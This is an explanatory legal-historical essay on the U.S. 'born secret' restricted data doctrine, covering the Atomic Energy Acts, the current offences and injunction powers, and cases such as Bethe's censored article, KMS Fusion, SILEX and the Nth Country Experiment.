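The best-known contemporary attack came from James Newman and Byron Miller, who had both worked on the bill, Newman as counsel to McMahon's committee and Miller on its staff, where he helped with the drafting. In *The Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), they wrote that the information section revealed "the atavistic depths" that the release of atomic energy had stirred.

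Quist reprints Newman and Miller's comparison, in which a primitive tribe has an image of the god of war that makes it stronger than its enemies, and lives in fear that someone will steal or copy it. The tribe builds a temple with walls and sentries. It chooses the attendants carefully, purifies them, and forbids them ever to see the whole image or speak of what they have seen. Readers in 1948 would have recognised the FBI investigations and the compartmentalization that Groves had imposed during the war. Newman and Miller also made the practical complaint that the categories covered a very large area of nuclear science, including much of general importance to fundamental research. Their comparison implies a further objection, that walls and sentries may prevent theft but cannot stop a rival tribe from carving its own image.

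When he proposed the definition, McMahon responded to fears that a commission with power over secrets would keep adding to them. He said that Congress had fixed the limits of restricted data itself, so the Commission could narrow the scope of the crime by releasing data but could never widen it. Ordinary classification offers nothing quite like this protection, because officials decide what becomes secret. But the protection does not resolve Newman and Miller's objection, since restricted data covered nearly the whole subject from the start. The limit was also somewhat less firm than McMahon suggested. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress let the Commission add substances to the list of fissionable materials, and data about producing them would then have become restricted too.

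A better defence was that Congress had tried to draw a narrower line, between science and technique, and failed. Quist reports that it came to regard atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. If so, any rule that freed the science would also have released some weapons information. The Commission could release harmless material later, but it could not recall a dangerous paper. This argument is strong for information the government already held but weaker for outsiders' work, because outsiders might not know that the rule applied to them, and the Commission could hardly release a fact it had never heard of.

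### Did Congress mean to bind private people?

Newman and Miller had no doubt that the restrictions applied whether data came from a government laboratory or an individual scientist's private research, writing that "the interdict covers them in either case." The clearest early statement of the born-secret reading thus came from critics of the section, one of whom had helped write the bill. Cheh calls their statement the only direct and unequivocal support for applying the controls to privately developed information. But their book appeared two years after the vote, and she found no evidence that the committee, let alone Congress as a whole, shared their view.

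She found very little else in the record. At the committee's hearings, a few witnesses spoke in general terms of keeping some private discoveries under control. Groves, for instance, did not think a startling discovery in a college laboratory should necessarily be published if it would upset national defence. Nobody tied such remarks to a particular clause. The chief worry was the manufacture of bombs, about which only the government had secrets. The Senate debated the revised bill only briefly, and neither it nor the House mentioned privately generated information.

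In *Restricted Data*, his 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein goes further, finding that the category's creators do not seem to have foreseen that others would read it as making private work secret from the moment it was created. "Nuclear Secrecy", a 2021 review of the book in *Secrecy News*, calls the power to classify privately generated information one of the system's stranger features and "constitutionally questionable".

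Government lawyers took the opposite view in 1979, when they told a court that Congress had been well aware of the need to keep such information confidential before any official had acted on it. They could not cite any congressional debate on the point, but they could rely on the Act's text and on the monopoly it created. The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. It also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material. It is hard to believe that legislators who took all plutonium into public ownership meant to let private discoverers control the knowledge of how to use it.

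Yet the monopoly can also explain the silence. If only the government could lawfully make the material, members of Congress could easily have assumed that only the government would have the data. The access rules also suggest this assumption. Contractors had to promise to keep people away from restricted data until the FBI had investigated them, which makes sense if the government holds the data, but not if the person under investigation already knows them. The phrase "lawfully or unlawfully, having possession" is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee modelled its criminal clauses on the Espionage Act of 1917 and took these words from it almost unchanged. The drafters of that law were thinking of codebooks and maps.

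Two other passages in the Act show that Congress had considered private scientists. Anyone who made an invention or discovery useful for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material had to report it to the Commission, normally within sixty days, unless a patent application already described it. And when the Commission supported research at universities and companies, it could not impose terms that prevented them from publishing, except where the law already prohibited it. The exception implies that section 10 might cover results from laboratories that the government did not run, but it leaves open whether the section covered someone with no grant or contract. Cheh reads the reporting duty as a sign that Congress may have meant to control important private discoveries that way, and so would not have needed to make them restricted data as well.

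Patterson's testimony is the main evidence against the view that nobody foresaw the problem. He had plainly told the committee that existing law did not cover private discoverers, and the committee then wrote a definition that did. It seems most likely that the senators wanted to be able to punish a private person who gave a discovery to a foreign power, but did not notice that their definition also made every such discovery secret before its author had told anyone. This explanation is compatible with Wellerstein's finding. The definition's wording covers private people, and a court that looked only at the wording would have little reason to exempt them, but the evidence that Congress deliberately chose this result is thin.

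The government soon recognised the weakness. In the summer of 1947 the Commission discussed the reach of the section with the Department of Justice, and in July Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission's chairman about what he called the problem of censoring development outside the official project. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, whether or not the government sponsored it. But he conceded that applying the section to private activities would raise difficulties, and he suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin", which could remove any doubt among laymen. The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee that oversaw its work, but Congress never added the words.

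## The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the law as it stands

Congress wrote the 1946 Act when only the United States had the bomb, expecting that only the government would build reactors. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. Meanwhile, American companies had become interested in nuclear electricity, but they needed restricted data to design a reactor, and the law gave them almost no access to it.

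Quist records two small concessions in 1951. Congress let the president share certain information on reactors and fissionable material with other countries, provided he first found in writing that the transfer would not endanger national security. The Commission also began admitting companies to study groups on atomic power.

President Eisenhower wanted to go much further. In February 1954 he asked Congress for two amendments, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *U.S. Atom Laws*. The first would let him tell allies, especially the commanders planning Europe's defence, about the use and effects of atomic weapons, but not how to make them. The second would bring private industry into nuclear power. The Commission supported him in a 105-page statement. According to Time, the commissioners warned that complete government dominance of the new industry could change American society as much as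 the technology itself. They thought nuclear plants might supply up to a tenth of the country's electricity by 1975.

Eisenhower (1954) gave the same two reasons in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* when the bill became law on 30 August. He added that American technicians could now help friendly nations build reactors. Quist sees this as a change in basic assumption. Congress had treated help with a reactor as help with a bomb in 1946, but in 1954 it relied on safeguards to stop other countries from diverting material to weapons, accepting some risk that the safeguards would fail.

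### The two definitions compared

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress kept the structure of the old definition but changed several words. The 1954 definition is still current.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
| Materials | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material" |
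| Energy | use of that material to produce "power" | use of that material to produce "energy" |
| What falls outside | data the Commission decides it may publish | data declassified or removed under section 142 |
| Test for release | "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |

"Design" is the most important addition for theorists. Under the 1946 wording, a theorist could at least argue that a weapon principle was not data about manufacture. The 1954 Act defines design to cover plans and drawings, the information in them, and the "research and development data" pertinent to that information. Research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so a calculation can be design information even if nobody has built or tested anything. The theorist's remaining argument is that the calculation must be pertinent to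 something that could go into a plan, and a general result in physics might not be.

Under the Act, "special nuclear material" means plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235, and any other material the Commission adds. The term excludes natural uranium and thorium. "Produce" includes separating the material from other substances, so restricted data covers methods of enriching uranium as well as making plutonium. The Act's definition of an atomic weapon excludes the missile or aircraft that carries it, if the two can be separated.

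Congress loosened the severe test for release, so an official can now ask whether the risk of publication is undue and give some weight to its benefits. Congress also told the Commission to keep restricted data under continuous review, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading information.

Neither change settled whether the category covers private work. Congress kept the words "all data" without adding the clarifying phrase that Attorney General Clark had suggested in 1947, although the committee that oversaw the Commission already had his letter on the question. Congress also opened the definitions with an instruction to construe its intent "from the words or phrases used" in them. The 1954 text is therefore somewhat better evidence for the born-secret reading than anything in the 1946 debates, but no one in Congress is known to have argued for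 that reading.

### Routes out of the category

The Commission no longer exists. Congress divided it in 1974, and since 1977 the Department of Energy has held its powers over restricted data. The routes out are in section 142 of the Act, which the U.S. Code's *Classification and Declassification of Restricted Data* gives with its later amendments. (The U.S. Code is the official compilation of federal statutes.)

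Restricted data can be released to the public only through declassification. The Department of Energy must declassify data once it finds that publication would pose no undue risk. For data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, it needs the agreement of the Department of Defense, and if the two disagree, the president decides.

Other data leave the category but remain classified, under the misleading name "formerly restricted data". This happens when the two departments agree that the information relates primarily to the military use of weapons and that the armed forces can protect it adequately as ordinary defence information. An officer with an ordinary military clearance can then see it without the special clearance that restricted data require. The government still cannot give it to an ally without a formal agreement for cooperation under the Act.

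Section 142 has a similar route for information about other countries' nuclear programmes, which intelligence agencies need to circulate. The department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly move it into a separate classified category called transclassified foreign nuclear information. Quist infers that foreign information must be restricted data to begin with, since officials have to remove it from that category. The American definition would therefore cover even what a foreign engineer discovers in a foreign laboratory.

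At first these transfers went only one way. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress that some formerly restricted data contained sensitive weapon design information and needed the stricter protection again. In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, the Federation of American Scientists expected that reversing transfers would have little immediate effect on the public, which could see neither category. It hoped the power to do so would help to abolish formerly restricted data, since officials could return the sensitive design information to the stricter category, declassify trivia such as the locations of former nuclear depots, and treat the rest as ordinary secrets. Congress granted the power in January 2013 for weapon design and foreign nuclear information, but formerly restricted data was still a separate category in August 2026. The power does not cover information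 that officials have already declassified.

### Controlling what has been declassified

After 1954 the Commission quickly gave industry access to restricted data. From April 1955 a company could get a permit to use the data in civilian nuclear work, and a new limited clearance gave its staff access to the less sensitive material. Officials declassified a great deal between 1955 and 1978, partly to make nuclear power a commercial business. Quist writes that some of this material helped other countries towards weapons more than officials had expected, and that India's nuclear explosion in 1974 increased concern about this. Under the interpretation current at the time, restricted data could never be restricted again once it had been declassified.

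Congress responded in 1981 with section 148 of the Act, which created a category called unclassified controlled nuclear information. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2018) lets the Secretary of Energy prohibit the unauthorised spread of unclassified information about the design of certain nuclear plants, the security of plants and materials, and weapon designs that were once restricted data. The Secretary must find that spreading the information could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, sabotage or the illegal production of weapons significantly more likely. The restrictions must be the minimum needed. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000, and criminal penalties are also possible.

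The department has not used section 148 to silence private authors, though the section appears to offer a second way to do so. Its regulations apply the section only to government information and exempt documents already widely available to the public. Congress narrowed the section to defence programmes in 1983. In the 1990s a departmental review recommended narrowing it again, to security information, on the ground that scientific information dangerous enough to withhold should stay classified.

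### The openness programme and the department's rules

That review was part of a wider attempt to release nuclear information after the Cold War. In 1992 Congress allowed the president to publish restricted data about the American stockpile if Russia and the other former Soviet republics agreed to do the same. It repealed the provision two years later. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced an openness initiative and disclosed more than 200 nuclear tests that the government had never acknowledged.

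The programme's most lasting product is a set of regulations, 10 CFR 1045, which the department issued in December 1997. According to Quist, neither the department nor its predecessors had previously codified rules for classifying and declassifying restricted data. The original version provided for an Openness Advisory Panel (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The department rewrote the rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) because changes in legislation and policy had made parts of them outdated, and the new version no longer provided for the panel.

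Much of the approach survives in the current regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Officials presume that some subjects are unclassified, including basic physics, most civilian reactor technology, and the dates and places of American nuclear tests. They presume that others are restricted data, including detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. For anything new, they weigh how much it would help a hostile state or a terrorist against its value to public discussion and the economy. They also consider whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must not classify it.

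Quist objects that this last rule does not fit the statute, under which officials can only release restricted data, not classify it. He doubts that the Act allows them to release information merely because the need for secrecy is doubtful. His reading of the text is sound, but the department's version is more favorable to authors.

The rule on privately generated information is uncertain in the same way. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify such information as restricted data. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then announce it publicly, without giving details. The earlier wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), was that the department "may classify RD which is privately generated", as though the information were restricted data before anyone classified it. The present wording is that the department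 may classify private "information" as restricted data, which suggests that it becomes restricted only when an official classifies it. But under another clause, new information within the definition is presumed classified until an official decides otherwise, so the department has not given up the born-secret reading.

Officials could let these rules lapse more easily than Congress could repeal the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set expiry dates for 10 CFR 1045 and other regulations. 10 CFR 1045 was to expire in five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after objections, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that an identical proposal is pending. If the rules did expire, the statutory definition and the offences would remain, but private authors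 would lose the protection of a required signed decision.

### Review before release

In the 1990s, Congress worried that declassification would accidentally release information about nuclear weapons. President Clinton had ordered agencies to declassify old records automatically, and any of those records could contain restricted data. Congress therefore passed legislation in 1996 and 1998 requiring agencies to check for restricted data before releasing them.

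In December 2025 Congress placed these requirements in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which deals mainly with the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to have the department's documents containing national security information reviewed for restricted data before release. The Secretary may not use automatic declassification where it could release restricted data. A companion section, the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, also applies to other agencies' records. Agencies must check these records page by page unless they have found them highly unlikely to contain either kind of data. The Secretary must report any accidental releases to Congress every two years.

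The second section still has a starting date of 17 October 1998, a sign that Congress was mostly moving existing law to a new place. The section affects historians because a State Department file from the 1950s that contains no nuclear secrets may still be withheld until someone confirms that it contains none. The Federation of American Scientists called the search for formerly restricted data one of the most vexing barriers to releasing historical records.

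### The present offences

These rules cover agencies' files and do not make publishing a crime. The crimes are in a separate group of sections, which the U.S. Code prints with Congress's amended penalties.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with intent | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for any foreign nation | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
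| Communication with reason to believe | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Receipt | Anyone | The same intent as in the first offence | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $100,000 fine |
| Tampering | Anyone | The same intent as in the first offence | Life in prison, or a shorter term and a $20,000 fine |
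| Disclosure by insiders | Present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and their staff, and anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient is not authorised | $12,500 fine |

Congress abolished the death penalty for these offences in 1969. In 1999 it raised the fine from $10,000 to $500,000 for communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. That was five times the fine for the graver offence of communicating it with that intent. In 2000 Congress cut the $500,000 fine to $50,000 and backdated the change, which suggests that the higher figure was a typing error.

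The first two offences cover attempts and conspiracies as well as completed disclosures. For the second, the prosecutor must show that the author had reason to believe that someone "will" use the data to injure the country or help a foreign one, not just that someone might. But the section does not expressly require the author to have known that the information was restricted data.

The tampering offense covers only records used in producing special nuclear material, or in atomic research that the government conducts or helps to pay for or that uses such material. It does not cover a private author who destroys private notes that were not used in such work.

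The offence for insiders, in a later section of the U.S. Code, is the easiest to prove because the prosecutor need not show any likelihood of harm, and it carries no prison term. A former weapons engineer who tells a spouse a secret commits it. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for the other four offences. They can also use other statutes, such as the Espionage Act, and would have to do so for formerly restricted data, since these sections cover only restricted data.

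### The power to seek an injunction

The government can prosecute someone after a disclosure, but section 2280 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code also lets it act beforehand. If the department judges that someone has broken the Act or is about to, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order forbidding the violation. The department must then show the court that the violation has happened or is about to happen, and the judge "may" grant a temporary or permanent injunction. Congress had put a similar power in the 1946 law.

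A judge who stops the publication of restricted data can cite section 2280, whereas the government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case. But section 2280 is hardly the "appropriately limited" authorisation that Justice White had asked for, because it applies to any violation of a long Act that also covers reactor licences and uranium ore. It does not mention publication or set any degree of harm that the government must prove.

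The section does contain one limit, which is that the act the government wants to stop must be a violation. An outsider who communicates restricted data commits a crime only with one of the two guilty states of mind, so the government must persuade the judge that the author at least has reason to believe the data will help a foreign nation. Showing that the manuscript contains restricted data is not enough. A warning letter from the department might help supply that reason to believe.

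The department may also have a way around the limit. Section 2280 covers violations of regulations as well as of the Act, and 10 CFR 1045 requires anyone who generates information that could be restricted data to have the department review it before releasing it. A government lawyer could argue that an author who skips the review violates a regulation, whatever the author believes about foreign nations, and that a court can therefore forbid publication. This would amount to a licensing system for writing about nuclear weapons, and it would face the constitutional objections to licensing that have been made since Blackstone.

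### A student's calculation

Suppose a physics student with no clearance or government money uses textbooks to work out a result about how a nuclear weapon functions. On the born-secret reading, the result is restricted data as soon as it exists, because it concerns design and the Act covers theoretical analysis. Using textbooks is not a complete defence, because under the department's rules unclassified facts can become classified when someone combines them in a particular way. The student could reply that basic physics is presumed unclassified, that any competent reader could do the same calculation, or that the Secretary has signed nothing. These are all reasonable arguments, but the student cannot be sure which would succeed.

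The student does not commit a crime by working out the result. The communication offences require a recipient. The receipt offence applies to someone who "acquires" restricted data, and even if that word covered working something out for oneself, the offence also requires an intent to injure the United States or help another country, which the student does not have.

Keeping the notes is not a crime either. Quist raises the possibility that a person without a clearance could create restricted data and then have no right to possess them, but none of the five offences covers possession alone. The government has no violation to enjoin as long as the student does not plan to show the notes to anyone.

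When the student shows the notes to a friend, the position changes, because a disclosure to "any individual" is enough. The friend's citizenship makes no difference in itself. The disclosure is a crime if the student has reason to believe that someone will use the result against the United States or for another country's benefit. The student almost certainly has no such reason if the friend is a flatmate who studies history, but might if the friend is about to join a foreign weapons laboratory. If the student once had a summer job with one of the department's contractors, the offence for insiders could apply, even with the flatmate. The prosecutor would then have to show that the student knew or had reason to believe that the result was restricted data and that the flatmate was not authorised to receive it. The government could seek an injunction only if showing the notes to the friend would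 be a violation, and it would rarely hear of the plan in time.

Posting the result online gives a prosecutor a much stronger case. The student knows that foreign governments can read it, and if it would help one of them, a jury could find that the student had reason to believe one would use it. The student's best answer is that a state able to use the result could have derived it from the same textbooks, and so gains no advantage. An injunction is also most likely at this stage. If the department learned of the plan beforehand, it could ask a court to forbid the posting, arguing that it would be a crime or that the student had not submitted the result for review.

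After the posting, a court could still order the student to take the result down, but it could not retrieve the copies. The result would also stay classified, because under the rules in force in August 2026, as reproduced in the eCFR, an unauthorised release does not declassify anything. People with access to restricted data must not confirm that such a result is secret or correct, because a confirmation can do more damage than the release. A physicist at a weapons laboratory who saw the post could not tell the student that the calculation was wrong. But if the department went to court, it would have to tell the judge why the result mattered, and anyone who had already downloaded it would learn that the government took it seriously.

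## How the law was applied outside government, 1950 to 2001

According to Quist, the government has only once gone to court to stop an unwilling private party from publishing restricted data, in the *Progressive* case of 1979. In other disputes officials asked, warned or bargained, and the private parties gave way or settled, so no judge decided whether the Atomic Energy Acts covered them. Many of them had once held a clearance or had seen government data under a permit, so they were not complete outsiders.

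### Bethe's article in Scientific American

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during World War II. In early 1950, after President Truman decided to develop a hydrogen bomb, Bethe wrote an article urging him to reconsider. *Scientific American* planned to publish it in the April issue, as the second part of a series on the weapon. In the first part, the physicist Louis Ridenour had attacked official secrecy for stifling public debate.

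Bethe had circulated a draft among colleagues, and the Atomic Energy Commission saw it. According to a history published in Scientific American, the Commission telegraphed the magazine to forbid publication after the presses had printed 3,000 copies. Gerard Piel, the publisher, asked which passages were objectionable, and the Commission replied that any details could compromise national security. At a closed meeting, it agreed to let the article appear with what the history calls "ritual deletions". Quist reports that several sentences were cut, while MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* reports four technical paragraphs.

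The magazine then melted the type and burned the proofs and the 3,000 copies. Piel's business partner, Donald Miller, had suggested burning the copies, telling the Commission's security officers that someone might reassemble shredded pages. The officers agreed, apparently without making the connection to Nazi book burnings.

The Commission did not obtain a court order, though the 1946 Act allowed it to seek one and made some disclosures a crime. Piel complied partly because he feared that someone at the Commission would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy or the House Un-American Activities Committee, and that the accusation would ruin his small magazine. To protect himself, he gave the story to the *New York Times*, which reported the burning on its front page on 1 April and defended him in an editorial.

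Physics Today's *H-Bomb talk restricted* reported Piel's statement that the deletions included information already in print. The Commission could still have had a reason to object, because readers might take Bethe's repetition of a published guess as confirmation from someone who knew. It had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb. But the deletions could do little to prevent such confirmation once newspapers had reported that the government had censored the article.

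Bethe's political argument survived. The article also ran that month in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950). In it, Bethe aimed to discuss the scientific, moral and political sides of the question and to correct technical misconceptions.

Secrecy did more damage to the debate by hiding the government's own advice. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, and Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing". Their report stayed secret until 1974. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) argue that a public debate might well have delayed the bomb without endangering the country. They also think secrecy gained nothing, because Soviet scientists independently recognised that such a weapon was possible. The second claim is easier to defend, because the first depends on a guess about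 how both governments would have responded.

### Private work on centrifuges

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that most reactors and some bombs need, so producers have to enrich the uranium. In the 1960s three government plants, which had cost about $2 billion, did all the enrichment in the United States. Gas centrifuges were expected to do the same work in smaller plants with much less electricity. That prospect attracted private companies but worried officials, because a cheaper process would let more countries make bomb material.

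Much of the progress on centrifuges was happening abroad. The National Security Archive records that the West German and Dutch programmes were commercial and unclassified, and that Brazil had already bought several machines. The Commission had released some of its own centrifuge findings, but it tightened control around 1960. According to Abajian and Fishman in *Supplying enriched uranium*, a report issued that year on the work of the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe was the last unclassified publication on centrifuge technology in the United States until at least 1973.

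In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four American companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and they complied. The companies had begun this research under access permits, which let businesses use restricted data for civilian purposes. A company that refused would have risked its permit and its chances of further nuclear business, so the Commission had leverage over them that it lacked over someone working only from library books.

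Around 1971 the Commission reversed its policy because it expected a shortage of reactor fuel in the early 1980s and wanted private investors to build the next enrichment plants. It gave seven companies access to its classified data on centrifuges and on the older process, and let them do their own research. One of the seven was Electro-Nucleonics, where Abajian was chairman and Fishman his assistant. They complained in 1973 that the Commission still had not declassified detailed costs, which made it hard for companies to plan.

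By then Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their centrifuge work under their own strict security and were building three pilot plants. The American companies' compliance had kept some knowledge out of circulation, but it had not stopped others from developing the technology. In the mid-1970s, despite European secrecy, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist employed by a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan's weapons programme.

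In notices of 1967 and 1972, the Commission set out a looser rule for newer ways of separating uranium, excluding centrifuges. Researchers could work openly until a process showed "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. Quist jokes that such information is classified at "adolescence" rather than at birth. The rule fits badly with the Act, which covers all data on the production of such material, whether or not the process works.

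### KMS Fusion

The 1954 Act relied on a legal distinction between civilian technology, which the government wanted industry to develop, and military technology, which it kept secret. Wellerstein (2014), in *News and Notes*, explains that laser fusion blurred that distinction. Researchers hoped to generate power by using lasers to fuse the hydrogen in tiny fuel pellets. Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, and some of the calculations overlapped with weapons work.

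Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, studied the idea under a Commission grant after attending a 1968 conference in the Soviet Union. He was also a consultant to KMS Industries, a Michigan company run by Keeve Siegel. When his calculations looked promising, the company applied for patents and planned to develop the process with its own money. In 1969 Commission security officials told Brueckner that the work was classified and he must stop.

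Brueckner and Siegel appealed to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let them continue under security restrictions. In an interview almost forty years later, Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but fair, and put the delay at only a few months (Wellerstein 2008, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*). Wellerstein notes that the letters of the time give a less friendly picture. Those letters are better evidence of how the two sides got on than Brueckner's later recollection.

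The Commission had a stronger claim over Brueckner than over an ordinary inventor. He had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953, knew how the hydrogen bomb worked and had begun the research with government money. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his early designs. He said he did not know that the weapons laboratories had already done secret work on laser fusion. Under the born-secret reading, the information would be restricted data whether he had borrowed it or discovered it.

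The Atomic Energy Commission's *Laser Classification Panel* (1970) includes a draft letter inviting experts to review the Commission's laser rules. According to the draft, scientists outside the Commission's programme were beginning to pursue the same lines of research as weapons designers. The rules defining restricted data applied to all US citizens, including those without government sponsorship, so the Commission had to tell these scientists that their work might be covered. Officials recognised how widely this born-secret reading would apply. The Commission wanted to give university researchers as much freedom as national security allowed, and it asked the panel whether the rules could be relaxed.

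Secrecy also affected the competition between KMS and the government's laboratories. In 1972 scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California published a paper on laser fusion in *Nature* that included material Brueckner had left out of his own papers because it was classified. He was upset, though he later said he could not blame the Livermore scientists or the Commission. The Commission decided what a private company could publish while also funding that company's rivals, which was a weakness in the system.

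KMS Fusion, the subsidiary set up to do the work, hired about 40 scientists and in 1974 reported producing neutrons from fusion. It came nowhere near generating power, because the early calculations had underestimated the laser energy required by a factor of about a thousand. Classification had little to do with this failure. Brueckner left that year, and Siegel died in 1975 while testifying to Congress. The private venture had begun in the hope of selling reactors, but it survived as a contractor for the government, which had once ordered it to stop. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc., in the Department of Energy's Laser* (1978) found that the company had fulfilled its federal contracts of 1976 and 1977 and made unique contributions to manufacturing the fuel targets.

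### The SILEX decision

In 1992 Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a laser method of enriching uranium called SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation). In 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it.

In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy decided that parts of the SILEX process were restricted data. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) gave public notice of the decision, as the regulations required, without identifying those parts. The department had earlier reserved such decisions for its two most senior officials, after public interest groups criticised the whole idea of privately generated restricted data (Secrecy News, 2001). An official called the classification procedure "non-adversarial", and the technology's owners did not contest the decision.

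A company that hopes to sell enrichment services has commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors, and it needs the government's permission to build a plant. An author may want to publish, so the owners' consent in 2001 is weak evidence that the rule would survive a challenge.

SILEX was the first case under the new regulations, though officials may have classified private work before. Secrecy News called the case unique, then printed a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the department's classification office, remembered at least one earlier case, involving another laser enrichment technology. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that some of KMS Fusion's technology had been considered classified in the early 1970s. A 2021 review by the Federation of American Scientists still gave 2001 as the most recent use of the power to classify private work.

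The public notice protects inventors from secret decisions, but a foreign engineer who knew the "reasonable potential" rule could infer from it that American officials thought SILEX might work. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists and other critics had opposed the process because they thought it would help nuclear weapons spread, a danger that classifying its details had not removed.

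### What happened to John Aristotle Phillips's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate with no clearance or access to government secrets, wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb. It was for an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. According to Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips used public sources and filled a gap with a guess. Dyson gave him an A. Dyson and Phillips then told the press about the paper because they wanted to show that there were no real nuclear secrets left. French and Pakistani callers asked Phillips for a copy, and he refused.

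Popular accounts add that the government suppressed the paper. TIME wrote that it "had to be classified by the Federal Government" and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap the student. IFLScience makes a different claim in the title of its article, *The FBI Once Confiscated a Student's Paper for Designing a Nuclear Bomb*. Lange, writing for Princeton's alumni magazine, mentions neither classification nor confiscation, and describes the Pakistani approach as a telephone call. No official record of classification or confiscation seems to have come to light, so it is uncertain what the government did with the paper, if anything.

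Officials could legally have classified the paper even though every source was public, because they can treat a combination of unclassified facts as secret. The department's rule requiring a signed decision by the Secretary did not yet exist in 1976. Under the born-secret reading of the law, an official could simply have told Phillips or Princeton that the paper contained restricted data, and reporters might have described this as classifying it. That would explain TIME's version, but it is only a guess.

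The paper is also weak evidence that design secrecy had failed. Princeton students and faculty argued for months over whether the device would work, and the paper's A in an arms control seminar was not proof that it would.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore laboratory had already run a better test, the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 and was named for whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons. It tested whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and without classified information. The laboratory employed three young physicists who had recently earned their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They worked from unclassified literature, with some computing and technical support.

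The experiment ended in 1967 with a design that nobody built or tested, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. The public version of the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) is heavily redacted, but it indicates that Livermore's weapons experts judged the design credible.

Some Manhattan Project scientists would not have been surprised by the Livermore design. Quist records that in August 1946 a committee of senior reviewers told General Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". One of several tests for including a fact in the Smyth Report had been whether fifteen people in a college laboratory could discover it within a year, although the rules excluded the construction of the bomb altogether. The Livermore physicists produced a bomb design with about a fifth of that labour, but they had twenty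 more years of published physics to draw on and knew that such bombs worked.

### Materials, time and confidence

One reading of the experiment is that design secrecy achieves little, because the main obstacle is obtaining the material. Groves testified in 1945 that producing uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task of the Manhattan Project, harder than building the bomb once the material was available. A government that needs years to build an enrichment plant can have a few physicists work on the design in the meantime. If they finish before the plant is ready, secrecy has not delayed the bomb. DeVolpi and colleagues, writing about hydrogen bombs, likewise doubted that mystique could long hold back a country with the resources and desire to build them.

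The other reading gives more weight to the fact that the three physicists ended with only a design on paper, and learned that it was credible because experienced weapons designers examined it. A new nuclear state would not have such reviewers, and would have to risk scarce material on a test or rely on an untested weapon. Its scientists might also be less able than three physicists chosen by a weapons laboratory. Published designs, or an official's comment on which guesses were right, could save such a state time and false starts. DeVolpi and colleagues accept that secrecy can slow the spread of weapons and hinder terrorists.

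The importance of that delay depends on who is trying to build the bomb. Two and a half years of design work may not slow a state that is still making its own material, but the same delay could be decisive against a group that has stolen material and expects the police to look for it. Design secrecy therefore offers the most protection when physical security has failed.

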